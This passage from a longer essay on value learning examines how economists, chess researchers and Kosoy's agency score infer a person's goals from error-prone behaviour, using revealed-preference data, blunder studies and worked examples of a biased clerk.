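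The rice and beans shopper does badly by this standard. A conflict like hers arises only if both purchases put more than two thirds of the money into the more expensive good. Each random purchase has a one in three chance of doing this, so only one random shopper in nine has any conflict. About 91% of random shoppers have an index of at least 0.95. Converting that share to bits, as in the agency score, gives her 0.14 bits, which is almost no evidence that she was pursuing anything.

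The random shoppers serve the same purpose as Kosoy's baseline over policies, but the comparison is looser because Afriat's index measures each random shopper against the utility function that best fits that shopper, rather than measuring them all against the same one. A high rank therefore shows that the purchases have the kind of pattern a goal would produce, but it isn't evidence for any particular goal.

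The baseline matters here as well. Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013), in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*, object that uniform random choice ignores what people actually buy. Budget lines may cross only where real shoppers never choose, so random shoppers often contradict themselves even though real shoppers never could. One alternative is to build artificial shoppers by combining choices that different real people made on each line. In a two-line example, uniform random shoppers contradict themselves about 12% of the time, while the combined shoppers do so either 25% of the time or never, depending on where the real choices fall on the lines.

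Cherchye and colleagues build the baseline from the shopper's own purchases. They keep her budgets fixed and shuffle the proportions in which she bought the goods, so the mix she chose in March might be paired with June's prices. If she pays no attention to prices, the real order should score no better than a shuffled one. In an artificial example with nine purchases and an index of 0.984, only 2.49% of the 362,880 possible orders scored at least as high, which corresponds to 5.3 bits.

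They applied this test to two years of food purchases by 494 supermarket customers. The average index was 0.95, and three quarters of the customers scored 0.93 or higher. But at the strict 1% significance level, the test could distinguish only 10% of them from random shoppers. In a laboratory experiment where people made 50 choices about sharing money with another person, it could distinguish 72%. A high index can therefore be very weak evidence that a supermarket customer has a goal.

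The supermarket result also supports restricting the goals considered. When Cherchye and colleagues considered only utility functions in which an extra dollar for other purposes is always worth the same amount, the median index fell from 0.97 to 0.84, but the share of customers they could distinguish from random shoppers rose from 10% to 24%. This is because the narrower class fits all shoppers less well, and random shoppers worst. Kosoy's penalty for complex goals relies on the same effect.

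People with goals can still fail the test. Cherchye and colleagues describe a household in which a coin toss decides whether Ann or Bob does the shopping. Ann always buys two units of cereal for each unit of milk, and Bob always does the opposite. The household counts as a random consumer, although Ann and Bob each have a definite preference. Anyone who always buys goods in fixed proportions also counts as one, since shuffling identical proportions changes nothing.

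### The Dutch households

In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) used Afriat's index to compare ordinary people with one another. They ran their experiment online with 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands.

Each person made 25 choices, each time picking a position on a straight line on a screen. Each position gave some points to a blue account and some to a red one. The line's slope, which changed at random each round, set how many points in one account a person had to give up for a point in the other. After the last round, the computer picked one round and one of the two accounts, each account with a 50% chance, and paid one euro for every four points in that account. A cautious person could put equal points in both accounts, and a bolder one could put more into the account where points were easier to get.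 Either approach satisfies GARP if the person sticks to it.

The average index was 0.881. Choi and colleagues also simulated 25,000 people choosing at random on lines drawn the same way, and the simulated average was 0.659.

| | Index |
|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 0.676 |
| 25th percentile | 0.808 |
| Median | 0.930 |
| 75th percentile | 0.998 |
| 90th percentile | 1.000 |

About 23% of the participants never violated GARP, and 45% scored above 0.95. Varian had suggested 0.95 as a threshold, for reasons he admitted were mainly sentimental, and economists still have no agreed cutoff. Comparing participants with random choosers is more informative. More than half of the participants scored above 0.925, compared with only about 5% of the random choosers. That corresponds to a little over 4 bits for a typical participant.

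The participants scored lower than the 93 Berkeley students and staff who had taken part in an earlier laboratory version. That group averaged 0.954, even though they made 50 choices each and so had more chances to contradict themselves. In the Dutch sample, with other characteristics held fixed, people over 65 scored 5.1 percentage points lower than people under 35, and women scored 2.4 points lower than men. People with the highest incomes scored 3.3 points higher than those with the lowest, and the most educated scored 2.6 points higher than the least educated.

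In their main analysis of 517 households, Choi and colleagues then compared the wealth of households with similar incomes, education and family structure. If the person who handled the finances scored one standard deviation higher on the index, the household had about 18% more wealth. Across their main specifications, the figure ranged from 15% to 19%. The estimate changed little when they added measures of past income, attitudes to risk, conscientiousness and expected lifespan. High scorers were also more likely to own a home, which Dutch tax law strongly favors.

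This suggests that the index partly reflects how well people manage their affairs outside the experiment. But the evidence is a correlation in a fairly small sample, and unmeasured differences between households could explain part of it. The link is weaker with Varian's version of the index, where it is significant only at the 10% level.

Afriat's index overlaps only slightly with another estimate of how noisy people's choices are. In a separate experiment, other researchers had estimated how often 624 of the same people chose at random, assuming a particular form for their utility function. People who chose at random less often tended to score higher on Afriat's index, but the correlation was only 0.18. When Choi and colleagues put both measures into the wealth analysis, each still had some power to predict wealth. How competent someone appears depends a good deal on which utility functions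 the researcher allows.

Choi and colleagues list several reasons why someone might violate GARP. People may misread a payoff, click in the wrong place, or use a shortcut because finding the best point is too much work. What they want may also shift during the experiment, in which case the violation isn't a mistake. The index doesn't distinguish between these causes, and neither does Kosoy's score. A shortcut can also prevent violations. Someone who deals with a confusing task by following a simple rule may make perfectly consistent choices that still don't reflect what they want.

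### Perfectly consistent and plainly wrong

Suppose a participant puts every point into the blue account in all 25 rounds. These choices maximize the number of points in the blue account, so the index is 1, the highest possible score. But the two accounts are equally likely to pay out, and blue is more expensive in many rounds. In those rounds, the participant could have bought more points in the red account with the same chance of winning them, and by not doing so gave up much of the available money.

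Always favoring the more expensive account would be easier to detect. Someone with 10 to spend who puts it all into that account chooses (0, 5) at prices (1, 2) and (5, 0) at prices (2, 1). Each time, the other bundle would have cost only 5, so the index is 0.5. The blue-account rule goes undetected because someone following it always chooses the same account.

Less extreme choices have the same defect. Suppose the quantities in the shopper's first purchase are points, with 3 in the cheaper account and 3.5 in the more expensive one. For the same money, the person could have had 4 in the cheaper account and 3 in the more expensive one. Both options give an even chance of 3 points, but the other outcome is 4 points instead of 3.5 under the second. The second option is therefore better whatever the person's attitude to risk, and economists say it stochastically dominates the first. Yet the first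 choice still has an index of 1, because a single choice can't conflict with itself.

To catch such choices, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each one, with the prices and the amounts swapped between the accounts, and calculated the index for all 50. Someone who cares only about the possible winnings and their probabilities wouldn't mind if the colors were swapped, so they should be willing to make the mirrored choices too. The mirror image of buying (3, 3.5) at prices (1, 2) is buying (3.5, 3) at prices (2, 1), which is what the shopper did in week 2. Adding it lowers the index from 1 to 0.95. If someone puts everything into blue when it costs twice as much as red, adding the mirror image lowers the index from 1 to 0.5. Any choice that puts fewer points into the cheaper account conflicts with its own mirror image.

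*Motives for Delegating Financial Decisions* (2023) uses a formal version of this test for two equally likely outcomes. People pass exactly when some utility function that respects dominance could explain their choices.

With the mirror images included, the average index in the Dutch sample fell from 0.881 to 0.733. Dominated choices don't account for all of that drop, since doubling the number of choices also gives ordinary slips more chances to conflict. The extreme case, almost always choosing the same end of the line, was rare (29 of the 1,182 participants). Choi and colleagues also measured dominance directly by dividing the expected payoff of each choice by that of the best option that dominated it. The example with 3 and 3.5 points would get 6.5/7, or 0.93, and a choice that nothing dominates gets 1. The participants averaged 0.959 and random choosers 0.920, so most people lost little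 this way, but they weren't far ahead of chance.

The stricter index, which includes mirror images, had no detectable link to wealth once Choi and colleagues accounted for the original index. They suggest that the stricter index is a noisier measure of the same ability.

A penalty for complexity wouldn't expose the blue-account rule, because "points in the blue account" takes about as few bits to state as "points". The mirror-image test works because the experimenters knew that the color of an account shouldn't matter to anyone. That knowledge is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, and it doesn't apply to every choice between two payoffs. Suppose a homeowner can buy a payout if the house burns down or a payout if it doesn't, and both events are equally likely. The mirror-image test would count buying more of the fire payout as a mistake if it costs more,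 but doing so could be sensible because money may be worth much more to the homeowner after a fire.

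## Chess players: slips, limited calculation and hard positions

Whether the homeowner made a mistake depends on what the payout is worth to them. Chess mostly avoids this difficulty because nearly everyone who plays a rated game wants to win. Computers can check how well each move serves that goal, so researchers can study where errors come from. A player may slip and make a bad move in a position they usually handle well. They may calculate too little and miss a strong reply. Or the position may be so hard that even masters get it wrong.

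Computers check moves in two ways. A chess engine such as Stockfish searches ahead and gives each position a score in pawns. Engines are far stronger than any human, but they usually can't guarantee that a move is best. A tablebase lists the result of perfect play from positions with only a few pieces, so it can show for certain whether a move there is best. Programmers worked out these results by going backward from positions where the game is over.

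### Hard positions

Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used a tablebase for positions with up to six pieces to identify blunders, which they defined as moves that turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. They took 24.6 million positions in which the player had a winning or drawn position from about 200 million online amateur games, and another 880,000 from about a million games between the world's strongest players.

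Their main measure of difficulty is the blunder potential, the share of legal moves that are blunders. Someone who moved at random would blunder at exactly this rate. Real players do much better, and a simple formula roughly describes how much. If a position has *n* legal moves, *b* of them blunders, and the player is *c* times as likely to pick any given sound move as any given blunder, then

blunder rate = *b* ÷ (*c*(*n* − *b*) + *b*)

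The best fit was *c* ≈ 15 for the amateurs and *c* ≈ 100 for the masters. This amounts to a Boltzmann model in which all sound moves have one value and all blunders another, with a rationality constant of 2.7 per blunder for amateurs and 4.6 for masters. The formula gives these rates:

| Blunder potential | Amateurs | Masters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 0.9 | 37.5% | 8.3% |

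A master in a dangerous position errs more often than an amateur in a safe one. In the games, players rated 2700, among the best in the world, blundered more often at a blunder potential of 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at 0.3.

Anderson and colleagues then tried to predict blunders in 600,000 amateur moves, half of which were blunders. Predictions from blunder potential alone were right 73% of the time, and adding other measures of difficulty raised this to 75%. Predictions from the players' ratings were right 55% of the time and those from the time left on the clock 53%, barely better than guessing. Adding ratings and time to the measures of difficulty didn't raise accuracy above 75%.

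This result is partly arithmetic. A distracted player who sometimes moves at random will also blunder more when more of the moves are bad, so a strong effect of blunder potential doesn't separate hard positions from slips. Positions that occurred thousands of times are more informative. In some of them the blunder rate hardly changed with rating, and in a few the stronger players blundered more often, which random slips can't explain. Presumably something players learn as they improve misleads them in those positions. Skill still matters within a given position. Across the 25 positions with the most blunders, rating alone predicted who would blunder with 62% accuracy.

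Players who thought longer about a move were more likely to blunder, even in the same position, probably because people think longest when they don't know what to do. This complicates the proposal in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* to give more weight to choices people make after longer deliberation.

Difficulty also affects which good move people choose. Salant and Spenkuch (2024), in *Complexity and Satisficing*, studied about 227 million endgame choices by nearly 250,000 experienced players. They treated a winning move as more complex if the forced checkmate was further away or the opponent had more replies. Players chose complex winning moves less often than simple ones. If every winning move is worth the same, the Boltzmann model makes them all equally likely, so an observer using it would conclude that players value simple wins for their own sake. Some may, but in an online experiment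 with nearly 4,000 players, people also judged complex moves less accurately.

Salant and Spenkuch used the same data to test Simon's idea that people satisfice, or take the first option that looks good enough. If players instead compare all the moves and pick the one that looks best, a winning move that becomes harder to judge will sometimes look better than it is, and players will choose the other winning moves less often. If players satisfice, they will more often reject the harder move and choose the other winning moves more. Players did choose the other winning moves more often, and among those with at least 1,000 recorded choices, Salant and Spenkuch could reject maximization for more than 80%. This makes no difference to Kosoy's score, because a player who takes the first winning move they find attains as much as one who compares them all.

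A tablebase can also miss practical difficulty. Two moves may both keep a draw while one gives the opponent far more chances to go wrong. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026) reports that some positions engines rate as equal reliably produce lopsided results between humans.

### How random the slips are

Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, rated players by their moves rather than their results. They had the engine Rybka 3 score the legal moves in tournament games between players of similar rating. In their model, the probability of a move falls as its score drops further below the best one. One number, the sensitivity, measures how small a difference the player notices, with lower values meaning finer judgment. A second measures how consistently the player avoids moves that they recognize as worse. For games from 2006 to 2009, the fits and the observed play look like this:

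| Rating | Sensitivity | Moves matching the engine's first choice | Average loss per move, in adjusted pawns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 0.080 | 56.3% | 0.056 |
| 2400 | 0.100 | 51.8% | 0.074 |
| 2000 | 0.143 | 46.1% | 0.115 |
| 1600 | 0.168 | 42.9% | 0.137 |

The adjustment is there because players gave away more when one side was already well ahead. One explanation is that players only want to win, so an extra pawn matters little to them at that point. An observer who thought they wanted the largest possible advantage in pawns would see this as carelessness. Regan and Haworth offer another explanation, that people judge differences in value in proportion to how lopsided the position already is.

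Their model treats every move as an independent draw, although they note that successive moves often belong to a plan. It also makes the best move the likeliest one for players at every level. McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) give reason to doubt this second assumption in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*. They trained nine neural networks, called Maia, to predict a human's next move, each on 12 million online games between players with similar ratings. The networks were most accurate on players near the level they had trained on, with best accuracies of about 51% to 53%. None of the ordinary chess engines they tested matched more than 46% of human moves.

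Positions with several equally good moves may account for some of that gap. But the Maia networks also predicted large blunders better than Leela, an engine that learned chess by playing against itself. So in some positions, the most likely move for players of a given level is a mistake. Skalse and Abate showed the Boltzmann model to be safe when a person takes the best action more often than any other in every situation, and these positions violate that condition.

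Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, report that their network Maia-3 predicts 57.1% of human moves, compared with 51.6% for the original Maia on the same test. Its accuracy improved substantially when it was also shown the previous seven positions, which suggests that a player's earlier moves reveal plans and habits. *Matilda* (2026) describes a related method that adapts to an individual player after only about 20 games. None of these networks infers a goal, so they can imitate a player's mistakes but can't identify them as mistakes.

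### Too little calculation

The usual way to weaken a chess engine is to limit how far ahead it searches. McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested 15 versions of Stockfish with different limits, which matched between 33% and 41% of human moves. Every version they report matched strong players better than weak ones, and the deepest searches best predicted players' moves at almost every level. This suggests that weak players don't simply calculate less, because if they did, a shallow engine should predict their moves well.

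*Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) proposes comparing players with an engine of about their own strength and using the remaining differences to identify behavioral causes of error. However, some of those differences may arise because engines and humans of equal strength have different weaknesses.

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, infer how much a person calculates along with what the person wants. They imagine an agent who prefers an orange star to a blue one when both are easy to find, but goes for the blue one when the route to the orange star takes a longer search to discover. The best route to the orange star is no longer than before, so the Boltzmann model can't explain the switch. Their model adds up the possibilities for how long the agent searched:

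P(action | goal) = Σₖ P(*k*) × P(action | goal, search stopped after *k* steps)

This takes little computation if the search improves its answer one step at a time, because one run with the largest budget also gives the answers for all the smaller budgets.

The first test used five simulated agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead in a maze with five exits. The model predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, and a Boltzmann model predicted 20%. This was a best case because the agents searched the way the model assumed. The advantage nearly disappeared with human data. In a game where one person describes a color and another has to pick it out, the two models were about equally accurate. In chess, inferring the budget from players' ratings was 44.2% accurate, compared with 43.8% for a method that varied how far players trusted calculation over instinct and 42.1% for a network without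 any search.

The inferred budgets seem to measure something real, because they were larger for stronger players, for players facing stronger opponents, and in slower games. But Jacob and colleagues assumed everyone wanted to win, so the chess experiment doesn't test whether budgets help an observer who doesn't know the goal.

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tests, in simulated puzzles, whether an observer can infer the goal of an agent that plans imperfectly. The agent searches for a plan until it reaches a randomly drawn limit on its search, follows the most promising partial plan, and then plans again. The observer keeps a set of guesses, each made up of a goal and a partial plan, and gives more weight to those that fit each new action. In one puzzle, an agent wants a blue gem behind two locked doors. It uses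 its only key on the first door without collecting the keys it needs for the second, and gets stuck. The observer still concludes that it wanted the blue gem.

An ordinary Boltzmann observer couldn't finish its calculations in the larger puzzles, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested one that received the agents' paths in advance to guide its calculations. This gave it an unfair advantage. The table shows how often each observer ranked the true goal first.

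| Puzzle (number of possible goals) | Planning model, halfway | Boltzmann with advance paths, halfway | Planning model, three quarters | Boltzmann with advance paths, three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3) | 56% | 44% | 67% | 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems (3) | 74% | 60% | 74% | 80% |
| Spelling with blocks (5) | 84% | 80% | 91% | 96% |
| Computer intrusion (20) | 87% | 100% | 87% | 100% |

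The planning model usually identified the goal earlier, but the assisted Boltzmann observer was ahead in every puzzle by the three-quarter mark. The planning model's clearer benefits were that it needed no paths in advance and that its inferences were more like people's. Eight people guessed the agent's goal along ten paths, and their average guesses had a correlation of 0.89 with the planning model's and 0.51 with the Boltzmann observer's. The Boltzmann observer did badly when an agent turned back, because it treated the return trip as noise. The planning model identified the goals of five human players 79% of the time in one puzzle and 73% in another.

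We can't use Kosoy's score to infer a goal from a single failure in this way. The stuck agent never gets the gem, so every policy does at least as well in that maze and g is 0. The score supports attributing the goal to the agent only if its policy gets the gem in enough of the other mazes it might have faced. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can use the failed attempt because they model the agent's errors, but they also have to supply a short list of possible goals.

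Recent work extends these models. *More Than Irrational* (2025) adds limited memory as a source of apparent irrationality. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) presents a way to choose the test situations that reveal most about how a person plans. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) reports that its best model identified the goals of unfamiliar agents 36% of the time after half their path and 57% after all of it, while the other models tested reached at most 29% and 46%. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) still uses Boltzmann noise, applying it to the estimated cost of completing a plan.

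*General agents contain world models* (2025) defines limited competence in a way that suits chess. An agent is competent if, for goals up to a certain depth, its chance of success is within a stated amount of the best possible. For example, a player can reliably find mates in two but almost never find mates in six. Kosoy's g combines the shortfall and the depth into one number.

### What a weak player scores

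Suppose a player faces 100 endgame positions, each worth one point, and half the legal moves in each are blunders. A policy drawn from a uniform baseline then has an even chance of being right in each position, as it did with the clerk's questions. By the fitted formula, a typical amateur gets about 94 right and a master about 99. A much weaker player, who is only twice as likely to pick a given sound move as a given blunder, gets about 67.

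| Player | Sound moves out of 100 | g for "win", in bits | g for "lose", in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very weak | 67 | 11.2 | about 0 |
| Amateur | 94 | 69.8 | about 0 |
| Master | 99 | 93.3 | about 0 |

Even the very weak player does better than 99.9% of random policies. "Win" and "lose" take about the same number of bits to state, so Kosoy's rule favors "win" over "lose" by a factor of more than 2,000 for this player and about 2^70 for the amateur.

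The same reasoning applies to a beginner who loses nearly every game. If the beginner wins one game in 20 and random policies almost never win, g for "win" is high. For "lose quickly", g is low because a random mover leaves pieces undefended and usually gets checkmated sooner than someone who is trying to defend. But if the prior contains only opponents the beginner can never beat, every policy wins at least as often as the beginner's, so g for "win" is 0 and doesn't show that the beginner wants to win. The prior has to include some opponents whom the beginner sometimes beats and a random mover hardly ever does.

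A baseline that favors short programs and penalizes computation would also give weak players less credit, since a small program that looks only a move or two ahead can beat many beginners.

### Scattered slips

The goal "win" easily beats its opposite. A closer rival is a goal that matches the real one except where the player slipped. For the clerk who got 90 of 100 answers right, adding all ten errors to the goal as exceptions raised g by about as many bits as it lengthened the goal, and adding only some of them does worse.

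| Errors treated as wanted | Bits to list them | Bits added to g | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 | 3.2 | −3.4 |
| 5 | 26.2 | 17.9 | −8.3 |
| 10 | 44.0 | 44.1 | 0.2 |

Marking the exceptions takes a few bits, which is more than the tiny gain in the last row. So we gain nothing by assuming the clerk wanted the slips, and we can conclude this without estimating how often the clerk slips or why.

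This holds only if no rule describes the errors more briefly than a list of them would. The Maia results show that chess mistakes have some pattern, and mistakes from a shortcut that always errs in the same direction have even more.

### One expensive slip

Scattered errors are harmless only if none of them matters too much. Suppose the clerk gets 99 of 100 decisions right, and those 99 are worth one point each. The table shows what happens as the value of the decision he got wrong increases.

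| Value of the missed decision | g, in bits | Best-fitting Boltzmann constant, per point | Boltzmann lead over random, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.3 | 4.6 | 91.9 |
| 10 | 56.0 | 2.2 | 53.3 |
| 20 | 31.1 | 1.4 | 28.1 |
| 50 | 1.8 | 0.06 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

When the missed decision is worth 100 points, the clerk earns 99 points in total. Half of all policies get the large decision right, and each of these earns at least 100 points, even if it gets everything else wrong. So g is one bit, about what we'd expect from someone who tossed a coin. The Boltzmann model gives a similar result. With a positive constant, missing the large decision is so unlikely that it outweighs the 99 right answers, so the best fit is a constant of zero.

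Under Kosoy's rule, the clerk still counts as having a goal, because goals other than his real one fit him well. If his real goal takes at least 20 bits to state, its log weight is −19 or lower. "Get as many answers right as possible, whatever they are worth" takes about 20 bits and has a g of 93.3, so its log weight is 73. "Get the small decisions right and the large one wrong" takes about seven bits more, plus a few to mark the exception, but he achieves it perfectly, so its log weight is only a few bits below 73.

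An assistant that tries to maximize the number of right answers will still get the large decision right, unless it has to get that one wrong to get two small ones right. An assistant that adopts the second goal will get the large decision wrong on purpose. With a uniform baseline, the rule would select the second goal if not for those few bits.

People's lives can resemble this clerk's. Someone may manage thousands of errands and bills well and then marry the wrong person, or put all their savings into a friend's failing business. If most of what they wanted from life depended on that one choice, a score based on what they attained is weak evidence of their goals, and the goals that fit best are those under which the choice was unimportant or intended. A chess player can also lose a game with one blunder after 40 good moves, but that blunder hardly affects a record of thousands of games.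 Most people make too few decisions as important as marriage for their mistakes to average out.

In principle, the remedy is to score the person's full policy, not just what they actually did. Suppose the large question could have been any of 1,000 equally likely questions, and the clerk would have answered 900 of them correctly. His g is then more than 600 bits, even if the question he got was one of the 100 he would miss. But to calculate this, an observer needs to know how he would answer all 1,000 questions, and his record contains only one answer.

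## A person whose errors all favor one wrong goal

Suppose the clerk decides whether to shortlist each of 100 job applicants, and the right answer is to shortlist only the qualified ones. He gets 90 right, as before, but this time all ten errors are cases where he shortlisted an unqualified applicant who flattered him in a cover letter. He shortlists everyone who flatters him, doesn't realize it, and would be embarrassed to find out.

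"Right answers" (goal A) takes 20 bits to state. Adding "and favor flatterers" takes six more. With a uniform baseline, Kosoy's rule gives these weights:

| Goal | Bits to state | g, in bits | Log weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 20 | 55.9 | 35.9 |
| Right answers, plus favor flatterers | 26 | 100 | 74 |

The wrong goal leads by 38 bits, a factor of almost 300 billion. Treating all ten errors as wanted adds 44 bits to g, as it did when they were scattered, but stating the flattery rule takes only six bits instead of 44. More evidence makes this worse, raising the wrong goal's lead to about 460 bits if the clerk decides on 1,000 applicants in the same way.

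The Boltzmann model makes the same mistake. Under goal A, its best fit to the clerk's answers beats random answering by 53.1 bits. Under the flattery goal he never errs, so the best-fitting rationality constant is infinite and the lead is the full 100 bits. After we subtract the bits needed to state each goal, the flattery goal scores 74 bits and goal A scores 33.1. If we treat every accuracy as equally likely beforehand instead of choosing the best fit, the flattery goal still leads, 67.3 to 29.4. A Boltzmann observer avoids this mistake only if goals aren't allowed to depend on flattery, and whoever decides what goals can depend on would have to know about the bias or leave flattery out by chance.

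### Pricing the computation

A baseline that penalizes computation can do better. The following calculation uses Kosoy's definitions but isn't hers. It gives each policy a baseline probability of about 2⁻ᶜ, where *c* is the length in bits of a program for the policy plus a penalty in bits for running it, using the program with the lowest total. As before, getting all 100 answers right takes 60 bits, 40 of which are the penalty for a long search.

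Suppose first that the bias is part of a shortcut. The clerk goes by how much he enjoys the cover letter and doesn't check anyone's record, which works well except with flatterers. His method takes 50 bits to describe, and no shorter one gets 90 right. For goal A, the shortest policy that does as well as his also takes 50 bits, so g is about 50 and the log weight is 30. He is perfect on the flattery goal, so only his exact list of answers does as well. That list also takes 50 bits, so g is again about 50. But the flattery goal takes 26 bits to state, so its log weight is 24, six bits less than goal A's.

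Now suppose the clerk does the whole search to find the right answers, then overrules them for flatterers. His policy takes 60 + 6 = 66 bits. The perfect policy takes 60 and does better on goal A, so g on A is at most about 60. If no policy shorter than 60 bits gets 90 right, A's log weight is 60 − 20 = 40, the same as the flattery goal's, 66 − 26 = 40. If a 50-bit shortcut gets 90 right, g on A drops to 50 and the flattery goal's log weight is ten bits higher than A's.

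| How the bias arises | Cost of his policy | Cheapest policy with 90 right | Log weight of A | Log weight of the flattery goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the cheapest shortcut | 50 | 50 | 30 | 24 |
| Added to the perfect method, no shortcut available | 66 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Added to the perfect method, shortcut available | 66 | 50 | 30 | 40 |

All three rows follow one formula:

A's lead ≈ (bits to state the bias) − (cost of his policy − cost of the cheapest policy that does as well on A)

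A's lead over the flattery goal can never exceed the first term. Any policy that scores as well as the clerk on the flattery goal gives exactly his answers, so it also gets 90 right. g is therefore at least as high on the flattery goal as on A, and A can lead only because it is shorter to state.

The formula is approximate because it counts only the shortest policy that does as well as the clerk. If eight shortcuts are each 50 bits long and get 90 right, the share of policies that match the clerk on A is eight times larger, and A's lead falls from six bits to three. With 64 such shortcuts, the lead disappears. A change of programming language could also erase it, since six bits is only a factor of 64. The lead doesn't grow as the clerk makes more decisions, because his program stays the same length. So even in the favorable case, this is weak evidence for what he wants.

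The formula also assumes that recognizing flattery adds as many bits to the policy as to the goal. If the clerk had to search for flatterers, and the search added ten bits to his policy but none to the goal, the flattery goal would gain another ten bits.

This suggests, as a rough rule, that an observer whose model penalizes computation will tend to treat a bias as limited competence when it comes with a shortcut that saves effort, and as a preference when the person goes to extra trouble for it. That is close to common sense. People who go out of their way for something usually want it, and MIT EECS's *To build a better AI helper, start by modeling the irrational behavior* attributes much irrationality to limits on computation, since nobody can spend decades thinking about one problem.

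### A habit, an addiction and a false belief

The driver who keeps passing a bakery because she used to work next door does so out of habit. The habit saves her effort because she remembers the old route, but the baseline does not account for that memory. If an observer has only a record of her trips, any program that reproduces them must specify the detour, which takes about as many bits as adding the bakery to her goal. If another route is just as slow and needs no such detail, "wants to arrive soon" and "wants to arrive soon and pass the bakery" tie.

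Her full policy is better evidence of what she wants. Her policy is to take the road she used to take, so if she had worked next to a bank, she would now pass the bank. If the prior includes worlds where she worked elsewhere, her policy often misses the bakery, so it does poorly on the goal of passing it. It is still a low-effort way to arrive fairly soon.

Addiction is a harder case. A smoker who says he wants to quit drives across town at midnight to find an open shop, hides the cigarettes from his family and keeps a reserve in the garage. Staying at home would be simpler and healthier, so by the rough rule he wants to smoke, and in a sense he does. But he also puts effort into quitting, by paying for a clinic and throwing away full packs. By the rule, he has both goals, and we can't use it to determine which one an assistant should serve.

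Effort to resist temptation is just as easy to misread. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) simulates a person who knows that a small reward nearby will tempt her away from a large one, so she takes a longer and more dangerous path to avoid the small reward. An observer who doesn't account for temptation might conclude that she dislikes it.

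Suppose a woman falsely believes that her tap water is poisoned, so she carries water home from a well a mile away. Her behavior follows a simple rule and takes a lot of effort, so an observer who assumes her beliefs are accurate will conclude that she loves well water. *More Than Irrational* avoids this error by modeling people as acting optimally given limited cognition and biased beliefs. Kosoy's ADAM can also represent the mistake in the woman's prior. But "the tap water is poisoned" takes about as many bits to state as "well water is better", so the two interpretations score nearly the same.

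Her response to a laboratory test could show whether she falsely believes the tap water is unsafe or loves well water. If a clean result would send her back to the tap, the false belief explains what she does before and after the test, while the love of well water explains only what she does before it. If she would dismiss every test, her behavior may never show which explanation is right.

### Kosoy's defense

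Kosoy is unconvinced by the evidence for the common objection that people don't have utility functions. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she suspects that much of the behavioral economics behind it doesn't replicate, but her main reply is that people disown their errors once they see them. She attributes these errors to limited computing power or information, vanishing error terms, or noise.

The clerk who judges by cover letters fits the first explanation well. The clerk who works out the right answer and then overrules it doesn't, because he had the information and had already done the computation. Kosoy's third category may cover him, since it includes any effect that isn't part of the person's "cognitive algorithm". But that category could cover almost any bias. Someone would have to specify where the algorithm stops and the interference starts, which is most of the work of writing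 an error model.

The score partly accounts for disowned errors, because a full policy includes what the clerk would do if a colleague pointed out the pattern. Suppose he would then get all 100 answers right, and the prior gives a 50% chance that the colleague speaks up before he starts. His policy now covers 200 answers, 100 for each case. Ten are wrong under goal A. Ten are also wrong under the flattery goal, because once he knows about the pattern he turns away ten flatterers. With a uniform baseline, g is 145.6 for both goals. Goal A now scores six bits better because it is shorter, whereas before it scored 38 bits worse.

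A third goal, "right answers, but favor flatterers until someone mentions it", now fits everything he does. If the last condition takes another six bits, this goal takes 32 bits and has a log weight of 168, against 125.6 for A. An assistant that adopted it would keep shortlisting flatterers until someone mentioned the bias. Penalizing computation doesn't put A ahead if the clerk adds the bias to an otherwise perfect method and no shortcut is available, because all three goals then tie at 40.

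So people's tendency to disown errors helps only if we assume that what they do after learning about an error reveals their goals better than what they did before. I think most people would accept this assumption for the clerk. It is still a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann say any method needs. It also isn't always safe, since a good sales pitch changes what people do too.

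*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a way to use the assumption. If someone's demonstrations ignore some feature of a task, a robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about it or wasn't paying attention. The robot therefore explains in plain language which preferences it has inferred, and people who see a mistake can correct it with new demonstrations. The clerk would get a message saying that he seems to prefer applicants who flatter him. This can work only for errors that people recognize when they see them described.

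Another objection is that a person may contain several agents, or may want different things at different times, as in hyperbolic discounting. *The self-unalignment problem* argues that people aren't aligned with themselves, which makes it unclear what aligning an AI system with a person would mean. Kosoy replies that the theory may need extending to such cases, but may also handle them as it is. Several agents in one person, or one person's successive selves, might behave like a single agent through superrationality, in which agents who reason alike cooperate because each expects the others to choose as it does. For example, a smoker who expects to reason tomorrow exactly as he does today can't plan to smoke now and quit tomorrow, because tomorrow he would make the same plan.

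Kosoy starts with the simplest model, a person with one set of goals, and would move on only when researchers understand it well and it clearly fails. She doesn't expect philosophical argument to settle the matter. That is a sensible way to do research, but the smoker who pays for both the clinic and the cigarettes doesn't look like someone whose selves have reached an agreement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the starting assumption that people's behavior is well described as approximately maximizing their preferences.

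### Shared biases and simple happiness

One critic of PreDCA, Kosoy's planned assistant, worries that people have too many systematic biases. Even a very capable method might fail to separate values that nearly everyone shares from a civilization's quirks, and the quirks could have awful consequences if an AI system acted on them. Kosoy's defense is also weakest against shared biases. If everyone in the clerk's office favors flatterers, no colleague will point it out, and he may see nothing wrong with it if someone else does.

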